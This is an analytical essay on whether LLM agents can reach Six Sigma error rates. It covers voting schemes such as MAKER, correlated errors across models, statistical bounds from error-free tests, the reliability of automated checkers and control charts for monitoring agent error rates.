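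MAKER gives every move to a fresh agent. The agent sees the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it must return the next move and the resulting position. The next agent starts from that position. No agent sees earlier agents' reasoning, so past mistakes can't fill up its context.

For each move, the system keeps drawing samples until one answer has k more votes than any other. Before counting votes, it discards replies that are very long or that break the required format, which the paper calls red-flagging. In early experiments, a model that rambled or garbled its answer had often become confused, and the researchers suspected that confused samples were most likely to share an error.

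The error rate after voting follows from a short argument. Let p be the probability that a sample is right, and take the worst case, in which all the wrong samples agree on one wrong answer. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, and its mirror image the reverse, so the first is (p ÷ (1 − p))^k times as likely. Those are the odds that the right answer wins, which gives

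error after voting = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))^k)

With 99 percent accuracy, p ÷ (1 − p) is 99, so requiring the winner to lead by one more vote divides the error rate by about 99. The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

| Required lead (k) | DPMO after voting | Expected errors in the whole task | Chance of a flawless run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
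| 1 | 10,000 | 10,486 | about 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 102 | 107 | about 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 98.9% | 4.08 |

With a lead of three votes, the system makes fewer than a third of the errors that Six Sigma allows but still fails two-thirds of million-step runs. A lead of four takes a third more calls and nearly guarantees success.

If t is the required chance of a flawless run and s the number of steps, the lead has to be at least about

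k ≈ ln(s ÷ −ln(t)) ÷ ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

rounded up. It grows with the logarithm of the length of the task. For a 95 percent chance of success at 99 percent accuracy, a task of a thousand steps needs a lead of three, a million steps need four, and a billion need six. The total cost therefore rises only slightly faster than the number of steps. But the formula needs p to be above one half. If a model is wrong more often than it is right, and its wrong answers agree, a larger lead makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

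Voting with so few samples also requires very small steps. At 99 percent accuracy per move, a sample that covers 1,000 moves is free of errors only about once in 23,000 attempts. The system would typically need tens of thousands of samples for the right sequence to collect even three votes.

### A million moves without a mistake

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on randomly chosen moves. Small models that answer without extended reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones, and gpt-4.1-mini was the cheapest commercial model for reaching a 95 percent chance of success. They calculated that it needed a lead of three votes, which is enough for that target if the model gets fewer than about 0.36 percent of moves wrong.

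The system then solved the 20-disk puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without an error. It would also have succeeded under a weaker rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts.

The errors were not entirely independent, though. The model's error rate was around one in 1,000, so if errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of about a million moves. The actual number was much higher, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of discarding them. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time. Discarding long and malformed replies removed only some of the excess.

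The researchers had missed this in an earlier check, in which they ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. At one error per 1,000 moves, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the lack of overlap was weak evidence that errors were independent.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds. The agents receive each peg as a list of disks with the top disk last, but on this move some agents read the list from the wrong end. They mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and tried to put disk 13 on it. The move was illegal because the top disk was disk 2. In the sample replies in the paper's appendix, two wrong candidates have exactly the same move and differ only in where the agent wrote disk 13 in the new position. The system counted them as separate candidates, but it would have combined their votes if it had compared only the moves.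 The right answer still won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples.

The result is an impressive demonstration that voting can suppress errors over a very long run. It is limited evidence about agent work, though, even setting aside how little one flawless run can show about an error rate. Every agent's prompt included a two-rule strategy: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Every move had exactly one right answer, and nothing outside the puzzle could change between moves. The command-line agents that Zhao and colleagues studied failed most often because they assumed something false about the task or the computer. MAKER's agents had little chance to make that kind of mistake because the researchers had already decided what the steps were and how to carry them out.

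The paper separates insight, which includes making a plan, from execution, and claims success only for execution. It also acknowledges that a short program could solve the puzzle. In a preliminary experiment, agents also decided how to split up multiplication problems, voting on both the split and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that agents can vote on a plan, but multiplication has a single right answer, which any correct way of splitting the problem leads to.

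### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested one-step agents and MAKER's voting rule on a less regular puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The player slides and jumps pieces to swap n of one colour at one end of a row with n of another colour at the other end. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the MAKER experiment, the prompt contained the full strategy.

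With 11 pieces on each side, or 143 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini finished 14 percent of its 50 runs without voting and 76 percent with voting that required a lead of three votes. With 12 pieces, or 168 moves, it finished none without voting and 16 percent with it. If errors were equally likely on every move, the success rates with voting would correspond to about 1,900 and 10,900 DPMO. MAKER's run had more than 6,000 times as many moves as the longer of these two tasks.

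The difference was in how the errors were distributed. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 percent on every move. In Checkers Jumping it was almost perfect on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces on each side it got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time.

An average error rate doesn't show this. Suppose a task has 168 steps, and a model never fails at 167 of them but gets the remaining one wrong 60 percent of the time, always in the same way. Its average error rate is about 3,600 DPMO, which is better than the 1 percent in the earlier table. If its errors were spread evenly across the steps, only about eight runs in a million would fail with a required lead of three votes. Because the errors all fall on one step, the wrong answer wins that step's vote 77 percent of the time, and only 23 percent of runs succeed. Raising the required lead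 to ten would reduce that to less than 2 percent.

Pushkin and Abbé give the model more context when its samples disagree. Their system then asks for the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and votes on the disputed move. A bad move can lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to notice and correct it. With this method, o4-mini finished 56 percent of runs with 12 pieces on each side and 76 percent with 13. The smallest possible step is therefore not always best, because an agent that sees only one move can't tell that it has made a mistake. The method also depends on disagreement, so it doesn't catch a wrong answer that every sample gives.

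The comparison left out red-flagging, so it wasn't a full replication of MAKER. Pushkin and Abbé consider it unclear how much red-flagging would help with systematic errors, where the model is confident in its wrong answer. A model that misunderstands a position can still give a wrong answer that is short and correctly formatted.

### A Six Sigma rate derived from a formula

In the Six Sigma Agent, Lyzr's system for business tasks, five samples vote on each atomic action. Patel and colleagues draw the samples from GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and groups answers with similar numbers, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. If the largest group contains at least 60 percent of the samples, a language model picks the best answer from that group. Otherwise the system adds four samples at a time,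 up to 13 in total.

The paper's results table gives 50,000 DPMO for a single GPT-4o-mini sample, 1,100 for five samples and 3.4 for the full system, which uses up to 13. The 3.4 figure is the same for invoices, customer-support tickets and contracts. A measured error rate is unlikely to match the Six Sigma figure exactly in three such different kinds of work. An appendix explains that the DPMO figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which gives the chance that a majority of independent samples is wrong. The paper doesn't report how many actions the system performed or how many errors were found.

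The formula doesn't give 3.4 either. With a 5 percent error rate per sample, it gives these results:

| Samples | DPMO in the paper | DPMO from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,158 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The paper also says that a model with a 1 percent error rate needs nine samples to reach 3.4 DPMO and one with a 2 percent error rate needs eleven, but the formula requires only seven and nine. These mistakes all understate what voting could do if errors were independent, but they suggest that 3.4 DPMO was the target rather than a result.

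A more serious problem is that the formula assumes 13 samples for every action, while the Six Sigma Agent stops at five if three of them agree. Three matching wrong answers out of five therefore pass. On a yes-or-no question, five votes always give one side at least three, so the system never draws the extra samples and the error rate stays at 1,158 DPMO. Requiring four matching answers would still let through about 30 wrong majorities per million. Requiring all five to agree would cut that to 0.3, but the system would then need more samples for about 23 percent of actions.

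MAKER's rule would need fewer samples. With a 5 percent error rate, requiring a five-vote lead gives about 0.4 DPMO if errors are independent. It takes only 5.6 samples per action on average, because the first five samples usually agree.

The paper's figures also conflict with one another. It reports that about 11 percent of actions were contested and needed extra samples. With independent errors at 5 percent, the right answer would get fewer than three of five votes in only 0.12 percent of actions, roughly a hundredth of the reported share. The software may have put equivalent answers into separate groups, or the models may have disagreed much more than a 5 percent error rate implies. The system also may not have followed the published rule. In two case studies, it drew extra samples after votes the rule would have accepted: a 3–2 split over the severity of a security problem and a 4–1 split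 over a sum.

Two parts of the process involve no voting. A single planner decides what the actions are, and voting on those actions can't recover one it left out. A single model also makes the final choice within the winning group. Two invoice amounts that differ by one digit may be similar enough to fall into the same group, and then that model alone chooses between them.

### The effect of a small correlation

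Patel and colleagues do consider errors that several samples share. They use a correlation coefficient, ρ, which is 0 if the samples' errors are independent and 1 if the samples always fail together. They say that ρ is about 0.4 for repeated samples from one model and about 0.08 for models from different families, but they don't describe how they measured it. If q is the error rate of one sample, their formula for the error rate after voting is

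(1 − ρ) × (rate with independent errors) + ρ × q

With 13 samples, q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.08, this comes to

0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.05 ≈ 0.004

or 4,000 DPMO, more than a thousand times the claimed rate. Almost all of it comes from the second term, which more samples can't reduce. The paper's own correlation therefore contradicts its headline result.

The paper reaches the opposite conclusion, that the system tolerates a correlation of about 0.99, because of an algebra error. Setting the formula equal to 3.4 per million and solving for ρ gives

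ρ = (0.0000034 − rate with independent errors) ÷ (q − rate with independent errors)

For 13 samples this is about 0.00005. The paper's equation gives one minus that amount, which wrongly implies that the system can tolerate almost any correlation. The paper's example uses 11 samples, for which the rate is already 5.8 DPMO without any correlation, so no value of ρ would meet the target.

Even 0.08 is probably too low for 13 samples, since the system has only three models and must use each of them four or five times. The paper reports a correlation of 0.18 for samples from one model when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, varies between them. The average correlation over all pairs of samples is then about 0.11.

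The formula is fairly pessimistic, because it assumes that when samples share an error, they all share it. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a gentler kind of correlation, in which a hidden common factor makes some questions somewhat harder for every model. With an unlimited number of models, the error rate of the vote falls only as far as

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) ÷ √r)

where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative share, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and r is the correlation between the models' hidden scores. A correlation of 0.08 between errors at a 5 percent error rate corresponds to an r of about 0.26, and the limit is then about 600 DPMO. To get below 3.4 DPMO, even with unlimited samples, the correlation between errors would have to be less than about 0.04. The two models of correlation disagree by a factor of almost seven about the result, but neither allows anything close to a Six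 Sigma rate at the correlation that Lyzr reports.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Measured correlations are usually much higher than 0.08. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 such items, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The standard correction for correlated votes is

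effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

which makes nine models worth 2.2 independent ones. As n grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so no number of models with this correlation would be worth more than about 2.6. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the vote, which stops shrinking as voters are added if their correlation persists.

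The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member alone. A panel of independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. On a second set of items, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points. More elaborate vote weighting recovered at most 11 percent of the shortfall, even when the weights were chosen using the right answers.

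All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. That is about 91,000 DPMO on the items where voting would give the highest confidence.

These items are harder and more ambiguous than reading a number from an invoice, and people often disagree about them. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items according to how much the human annotators disagreed, but the grouping explained only 7 percent of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5 percent with ten. The correlation may still be much lower on simple, well-defined steps, but it would need to be about ten times lower, and probably far more, for 13 votes at a 5 percent error rate to reach 3.4 DPMO.

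Shared errors do the most damage when models choose the same wrong answer, because their votes add up. Patel and colleagues assume this is rare. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on existing records of multiple-choice answers. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and more accurate models shared more errors even when they came from different companies. Voting may therefore remove a smaller share of errors as models improve, even though better models make fewer of them.

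Later results agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote could not identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster look wrong, but for human forecasters it is usually only 0.1 to 0.3.

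Many published successes of voting are consistent with these results. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) points out that these successes mostly come from comparing several samples from a model with one sample from the same model. A customer who could use the strongest available model needs to know whether voting beats that model, and often it doesn't.

The puzzle experiments are the main evidence on the other side. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves in Checkers Jumping were largely different for different models, so a mixed panel might get past moves that would leave a single member stuck. The contrast makes some sense. Models learn facts and common misconceptions from much the same text, and examiners write the wrong options in a multiple-choice test to be tempting. There is less reason for every model to make the same slip when carrying out a known procedure.

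A vendor could settle the question for its own system by measuring shared errors directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times, counts how often samples from two different models give the same wrong answer, and compares that with the number expected from the models' separate error rates. A vendor would find the same count on its own system's actions more useful than a correlation from someone else's test.

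### Which steps an agent can put to a vote

A step suits voting if the system can ask for several answers without side effects, software can tell whether two answers are the same, and the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Extracting a date from a contract or applying a stated rule to a known amount will often qualify. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) covers a good business example, determining the tax on sales between countries. Under the limited rules of its test, every case has one right answer, and the work divides into a fixed series of decisions about the type of goods, the country, the rate, any exemption, and whether the buyer must account for the tax instead of the seller.

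A direct check, where one exists, is better than a vote. A few lines of code could have rejected the illegal move at step 10,241 of MAKER's run, however many agents had voted for it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes MAKER's voting, which it calls "stochastic redundancy", from a rule that forces the answer. Voting reduces random errors, but a rule can also catch a mistake that appears in every sample. For code, the direct check is to run tests, provided they cover what the user asked for.

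When an action is irreversible, agents have to vote before it is taken. For a payment, a system can ask several agents to propose the details, compare the amounts and recipients, and send it once. The vote helps protect against a wrong amount or recipient, but not against errors in sending the payment. If the connection drops after the bank has received the instruction, an agent may take the silence for a failure and pay again. Patel and colleagues say that their system uses idempotency protocols for tool actions, meaning that a repeated call has no further effect. A bank can do this by recognising a payment's reference number, but most email systems will deliver the same message twice.

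Agents that vote on a proposed action may also share a false premise. If the customer record they all read is out of date, they may all agree on the wrong account. Before an action that can't be undone, a check from a separate source, such as a call to the customer, is more useful than eight more samples of the same reasoning.

Voting is poorly suited to open-ended work for a different reason. Two good plans or reports rarely match, so a system has to group answers by similarity, and the most typical answer isn't necessarily the best. Parts of such work can still go to a vote. For example, a system can take five readings of each sales figure quoted in a market report and keep the majority reading.

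Decisions based on incomplete evidence are the hardest case. Wang, Feng and colleagues found that 2025 models had a 2.9 percent error rate for retrieval. At that rate, requiring the winning answer to lead by four votes would give about 0.8 DPMO if errors were independent. At the 60.5 percent error rate they found for decision-making, voting would raise the error rate further whenever the wrong samples agreed with one another.

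## How much evidence a claim of 3.4 per million needs

A formula for voting can predict a rate of 3.4 DPMO, but only a test can show that an agent achieves it. In the simplest test, an agent performs many steps and checking finds no defects. The lowest defect rate this result can support depends on the number of steps, whether errors cluster, how reliable the checking was, and whether the agent has stayed the same since.

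### The zero-failure bound

An agent with a low error rate will often get through a short test without a mistake, so a clean test never shows that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of n clean steps in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would give a clean test less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate left is the 95 percent upper limit:

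(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects. If none of 1,500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate is probably below 1 in 500. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact form for small trials.

Solving for n gives the length of the test:

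| Claim | Highest defect rate allowed | Flawless trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sigma per step | 6,210 DPMO | 481 steps |
| 5 sigma per step | 233 DPMO | about 12,900 steps |
| 6 sigma per step | 3.4 DPMO | about 881,000 steps |
| 99% task success | 1 run in 100 | 299 runs |
| 99.9% task success | 1 run in 1,000 | 2,995 runs |

If each run takes 294 steps, 2,995 runs come to about 881,000 steps, so showing 99.9 percent task success takes as much testing as showing six sigma per step.

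An agent with a true rate of exactly 3.4 DPMO has only a 5 percent chance of passing this test, because it makes three errors in 881,000 steps on average. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, an agent needs a true rate of about 0.12 DPMO, which is 28 times lower than the claimed rate. A longer test can allow some errors, and about 1.4 million steps with one error, or 1.85 million with two, would also support a claim of 3.4 DPMO. But the tester has to choose the length in advance. If a vendor restarts the count after every error, even an agent at 5 DPMO will eventually pass, since about one in 80 attempts will reach 881,000 steps without an error.

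Even if the steps are fairly easy to run, checking them usually takes a lot of work. At one minute per step, a person would need about 14,700 hours to check 881,000 steps, or roughly seven years of full-time work.

### MAKER's million moves

MAKER, the voting system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, made 1,048,575 moves without an error. The 95% upper limit on its error rate is therefore 2.996 ÷ 1,048,575, or about 2.9 per million, just below the Six Sigma figure of 3.4 per million.

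The same result looks much weaker when counted in whole runs. MAKER completed one run out of one, and a system that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of doing that. This 5 percent lower bound on the success rate is equivalent to the upper bound of 2.9 errors per million moves, because about 5 percent of million-move runs would be flawless at that error rate.

The limit also applies only to this puzzle and its mix of moves. Half of the moves only shift the smallest disk, which takes almost no thought. For the other 524,287, which include the move that took 18 rounds of voting, the upper limit is 5.7 per million, above the Six Sigma figure of 3.4.

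The true rate may be far below either limit. The voting formula predicts about 0.001 errors per million moves if errors are independent, the base error rate is 1 in 1,000, and the winning answer needs a three-vote lead. But MAKER's errors were not entirely independent, so the true rate is probably higher than that.

### When a million steps count as fewer

The 3 ÷ n bound assumes that errors occur independently. Agents' errors tend to cluster, so the same number of error-free steps supports a weaker claim. If errors come in bursts of five, an agent at 3.4 DPMO starts a burst only 0.68 times per million steps and can go much longer without an error. The upper limit becomes 15 ÷ n, and a test for 3.4 DPMO needs 4.4 million error-free steps. An error-free test contains no bursts to measure, so the tester has to estimate their length from other runs.

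Failures can also concentrate in particular tasks. Suppose a company runs 100 tasks 30 times each and sees no failures in 3,000 runs. If the agent either always succeeds at a task or always fails, the repeats add nothing, and the company has 100 independent results instead of 3,000. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 percent, not 0.1 percent. For cases in between, the correction for correlated votes gives a rough answer. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.3, the 3,000 runs are worth

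3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.3) ≈ 309

independent ones, and the limit is about 1 percent. The company would learn more from 3,000 different tasks.

### Errors made by the checker

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends two questions about any report of zero events: how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The second matters at least as much for agents. If d is the share of real defects that a checker catches, and f is the share of correct steps that it wrongly flags, then

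reported rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same relation for correct answers instead of defects. If the true rate is 3.4 DPMO and the checker catches every defect but also flags 1 correct step in 1,000, it will report about 1,003 DPMO, or 4.6 sigma. Only about 3 of every 1,003 flags will be real defects. A checker that raises no false alarms but misses half the defects will report 1.7 DPMO, half the true rate.

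If d and f are known, the tester can work backwards:

p = (reported rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates d and f from items that both people and the judge have labelled. Its confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both the labelled items and the test.

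The correction works well when the defect rate is a few percent, but it is useless near 3.4 DPMO. If the tester believes f is 1,000 per million and it is really 990, the true defect rate is about 13 DPMO instead of the estimated 3.4. Measuring f to within 3.4 per million would take roughly 330 million correct steps.

Having people recheck every flagged step takes much less work. A test of 881,000 steps would produce about 900 flags, which one person could review in two days at a minute each. This review removes the false alarms but doesn't find the defects the checker missed. If the checker catches only half of all defects, the zero-failure limit doubles to 6 ÷ n, and the test needs about 1.8 million steps with no confirmed defects.

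### Testing the inspector before the product

Factories test their inspection before they use it to judge a process, a practice called measurement system analysis. For pass-or-fail inspection, an engineer collects parts whose condition is known, including plenty of bad ones, and mixes them up. Several inspectors judge every part, then judge them all again in a different order. The engineer counts the bad parts they passed, the good parts they rejected, and how often they disagreed with one another or with their own earlier verdicts. If the inspection is poor, the factory fixes it before calculating a defect rate.

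Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, ran a similar test on automated judges of agent work. A scripted agent handled refund requests at a simulated support desk, always correctly. Software then planted one fault in a copy of a run, such as skipping the eligibility check before a refund. The judges saw 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. The judges in this table were small open models with 14 billion or 8 billion parameters:

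| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, sees only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% |
| 14B, told to check every step | 86% | 0% |
| 14B, majority of three step checks | 84% | 1% |
| 8B, told to check every step | 99% | 100% |

The 8B judge detected nearly every fault because it flagged nearly every run, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. The judge given only the reply did not detect these faults, since it flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the clean runs they came from.

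The 14B judge that checked every step did much better, but it almost always missed some faults. Mohammadi planted four different invented promises in the agent's replies. The judge flagged one of them every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. It raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but this is limited evidence because the 95 percent interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6 percent. (The 3 ÷ n rule gives 3 percent because it puts all 5 percent of the error on one side.) If 5 percent of real runs were faulty, a false-alarm rate of 3.6 percent would make nearly half the judge's flags wrong.

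Longer and messier trajectories are harder to judge. On the research-agent runs that Wang, Feng and colleagues labelled, the auditor with the best overall score was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a system that tracked each claim and its supporting evidence. It found 67 percent of error spans in the easier runs and 41 percent in the harder ones. With a plain prompt, the same model found 22 and 13 percent. About a third of the best auditor's flags were wrong, and every run in the test contained at least one error, so a larger share of its flags would probably be wrong on mostly clean runs.

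A check can also fail because nobody connected it properly. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch. By the 3 ÷ n rule, that would suggest fewer than 3 percent were defective, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in the same batch.

The language model that judged the conversations had often flagged such problems, including a suspected bug in 125 of one set of 220 conversations, mostly in how the agent handled order confirmations. But it could score conversations only on intent, brand voice and personalization, so it recorded nearly all the confirmation problems under brand voice. The gate didn't use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues point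 out that the Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true defect rate from a gate that reports no defects. A few planted defects would probably have exposed the missing connection.

Human judgment isn't precise enough to serve as a reference for a rate this low either. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts separately labelled each step of tool-using agents' runs. They agreed on 89.1 percent of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. That is respectable for difficult material, but it means about 109,000 disagreements per million steps. A claim of 3.4 DPMO makes sense only for defects that are much easier to recognise, such as a payment that doesn't match the invoice.

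A checker's error rates may also change when the agent does, so a company that replaces its agent should test its checker again. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads. The paper recommends auditing a random sample of the new agent's runs, although it does not test its full procedure with live judges.

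### A rate for a process that stays the same

Last month's defect rate predicts next month's only if the process hasn't changed. Quality engineers say a process is in statistical control when its results vary no more than chance would explain. Minitab's *Assistant Binomial and Poisson Capability* tells users to check for this, and to find and remove the causes of any instability, before they estimate what a process can do.

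An agent's defect rate can easily change. The supplier may update the model, a developer may rewrite a prompt, or a tool may start returning results in a different format. Customers can also change the rate by sending different work. Suppose an agent fails 1 percent of routine refunds and 10 percent of disputed ones. If disputes rise from 20 to 40 percent of requests, its overall failure rate rises from 2.8 to 4.6 percent, even though the agent hasn't changed.

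A company that checks 2,000 steps a week would need more than eight years to check 881,000, and its agent would have changed many times by then. The evidence has to come from one fixed version of the agent, so the test has to finish before that version is replaced. The company also needs some way to notice when that version's behaviour changes.

### A control chart for agent errors

Factories watch for changes in defect counts with a version of the control chart. The method assumes that defects are rare and independent, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The customary limits are three standard deviations on either side of the average:

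limits = average ± 3 × √average

Suppose an agent has made errors at a steady 2,000 DPMO, and the company checks 2,000 steps every week. It expects four errors a week, with a standard deviation of two. The upper limit is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, as in the worked example in ASTM's *A Primer on the Poisson Distribution and Applications in Quality Control*. There is no lower limit because it would be negative. The company should investigate any week with 11 or more errors, since chance alone would produce such a week only about once in 350 weeks.

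With so few errors, the chart is slow to detect moderate changes. If the agent's error rate doubles, the errors in any given week have only an 18 percent chance of exceeding the limit, so the company would wait more than five weeks on average to detect the change. If the rate triples, the chance is 65 percent.

When the number of steps varies from week to week, the company can plot the error rate instead of the count. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives the limits as

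λ ± 3 × √(λ ÷ k)

where λ is the average number of defects per unit of work and k is the number of units inspected. If a unit is 1,000 steps, λ in this example is 2. In a week with 18,000 checked steps, k is 18, and the limits are 1 and 3 errors per 1,000 steps, or 1,000 and 3,000 DPMO. A doubled error rate would then have about a 98 percent chance of crossing the upper limit in the first week. The larger sample also provides a useful lower limit. A week below 1,000 DPMO could mean that the agent has improved or that the checker has stopped working.

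If errors come in bursts, the count will exceed the limit too often. The company can avoid this by counting each burst as one error.

These charts work best when each sample contains at least four to six expected errors, according to Quality Digest, so they become less useful as quality improves. At 3.4 DPMO, each point on the chart needs about 1.2 million checked steps to average four errors. A company that checked 2,000 steps a week would find one error every three years or so, on average. If the error rate then became ten times worse, the next error would still take an average of about 15 weeks to appear.

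### What a company can measure at ordinary cost

A company can measure the base error rate of each kind of step before any voting or repair. If 10 of 1,000 sampled steps are wrong, the estimated rate is 1 percent, plus or minus about 0.6 percentage points. Meyerson and colleagues took such samples before MAKER's full run, but they acknowledge that other work may be harder to sample than a puzzle whose answers are known. Each kind of step needs its own sample because the average error rate can be low even when one kind usually fails.

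Testing whole tasks takes fewer trials than testing single steps, because the failure rates worth measuring are higher. A company that runs 300 different tasks and sees six failures can put the failure rate between about 0.7 and 4.3 percent. It can then run some of the tasks five or ten times each to see whether the failures are scattered or concentrated in a few tasks. If they are scattered, retrying may be enough, but tasks that fail repeatedly need a better agent or a person.

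A company can measure how well its checker detects errors by planting known ones in agent runs. If the checker catches 80 of 100 planted errors of one kind, its detection rate for that kind is probably between 71 and 87 percent. Each faulty run should have a clean copy, as in the test by Mohammadi, to show how often the checker flags correct work. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than an agent's own, and the mix of kinds will differ. Real errors that customers report later are good additions to the test set because the checker has already missed them.

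## Setting a target for agent work

A company that knows its agent's error rates still has to decide how low they need to be. Its customers care whether the whole task succeeds, such as whether a refund goes to the right person. A target per step, whether 3.4 DPMO or some other number, is useful only if it helps the company complete tasks successfully often enough and keep failures from costing too much.

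### The case for a target per step

A company can use an agent's error rate per step to estimate how often it will fail on long tasks before trying them. For example, an agent that fails 5,000 of every million 40-step tasks has a 99.5 percent success rate. If every error is fatal, its error rate is about 125 DPMO per step. At that rate, it would fail nearly 49,000 of every million 400-step tasks.

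A company can also divide a requirement for the whole task among the teams that build the parts. When failures are rare, the teams' allowances add up to the total. Suppose a company accepts 5,000 failures per million tasks. It might allow 1,000 for misunderstood instructions, 1,500 for bad plans, 500 for the search tool and 2,000 for actions. Each team then has a number to test against. If the search team gets its failures down to 100, the planning team can have the other 400.

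Such a budget also shows where further improvement would be wasted. iSixSigma gives the example of a six-sigma mobile phone on a three-sigma network. At the conventional defect rates, the network fails almost 20,000 times as often as the phone, so the owner would not notice better hardware. An agent with a nearly perfect file editor and an unreliable planner would likewise gain little from a better editor.

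Error rates for each kind of step help developers see what to fix, as with the research agents that made most of their errors in decisions and few in retrieval. But this works only if people can identify the step that caused a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues labeled the origin of each failure, meaning the earliest harmful deviation, while earlier annotators had labeled the decisive step, the one whose correction would have saved the run. In 37 of the 88 failed runs compared, Wang, Wen and colleagues placed the origin before the decisive step. A company has to pick one of these definitions, because the choice may change which team is held responsible for a failure.

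Some failures start outside any team's steps. In 13 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues labelled, the fault arose while someone was setting the goal, limits and permissions. A failure budget therefore needs an allowance for faults in the instructions.

### What software engineers made of Six Sigma

Software engineers have argued since the 1990s, long before AI agents, about applying Six Sigma to work without physical parts. The software consultant Robert Binder (1997) argued in *Can a manufacturing quality model work for software?* that the six-sigma approach to hardware "simply does not work" for software quality. He pointed out that the term is both a parameter in statistical models of manufactured goods and a slogan for high quality.

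The main difficulty is that agent work lacks a tolerance. An engineer can measure how many standard deviations a shaft's width is from its limit, but there is no comparable measure for a wrong line of code or an email sent to the wrong customer.

In *Demystifying Six Sigma Metrics in Software*, Ajit Shenvi of Philips, who supports Six Sigma, acknowledges two further problems. A program behaves the same way every time under the same conditions, so it has no inherent variation, and the sample size is almost always one because a company develops a single program. He still treats each line of code as an opportunity, "for want of better measure", and concedes that people can manipulate the count. Six defects per thousand lines then come to 6,000 DPMO, or about four sigma.

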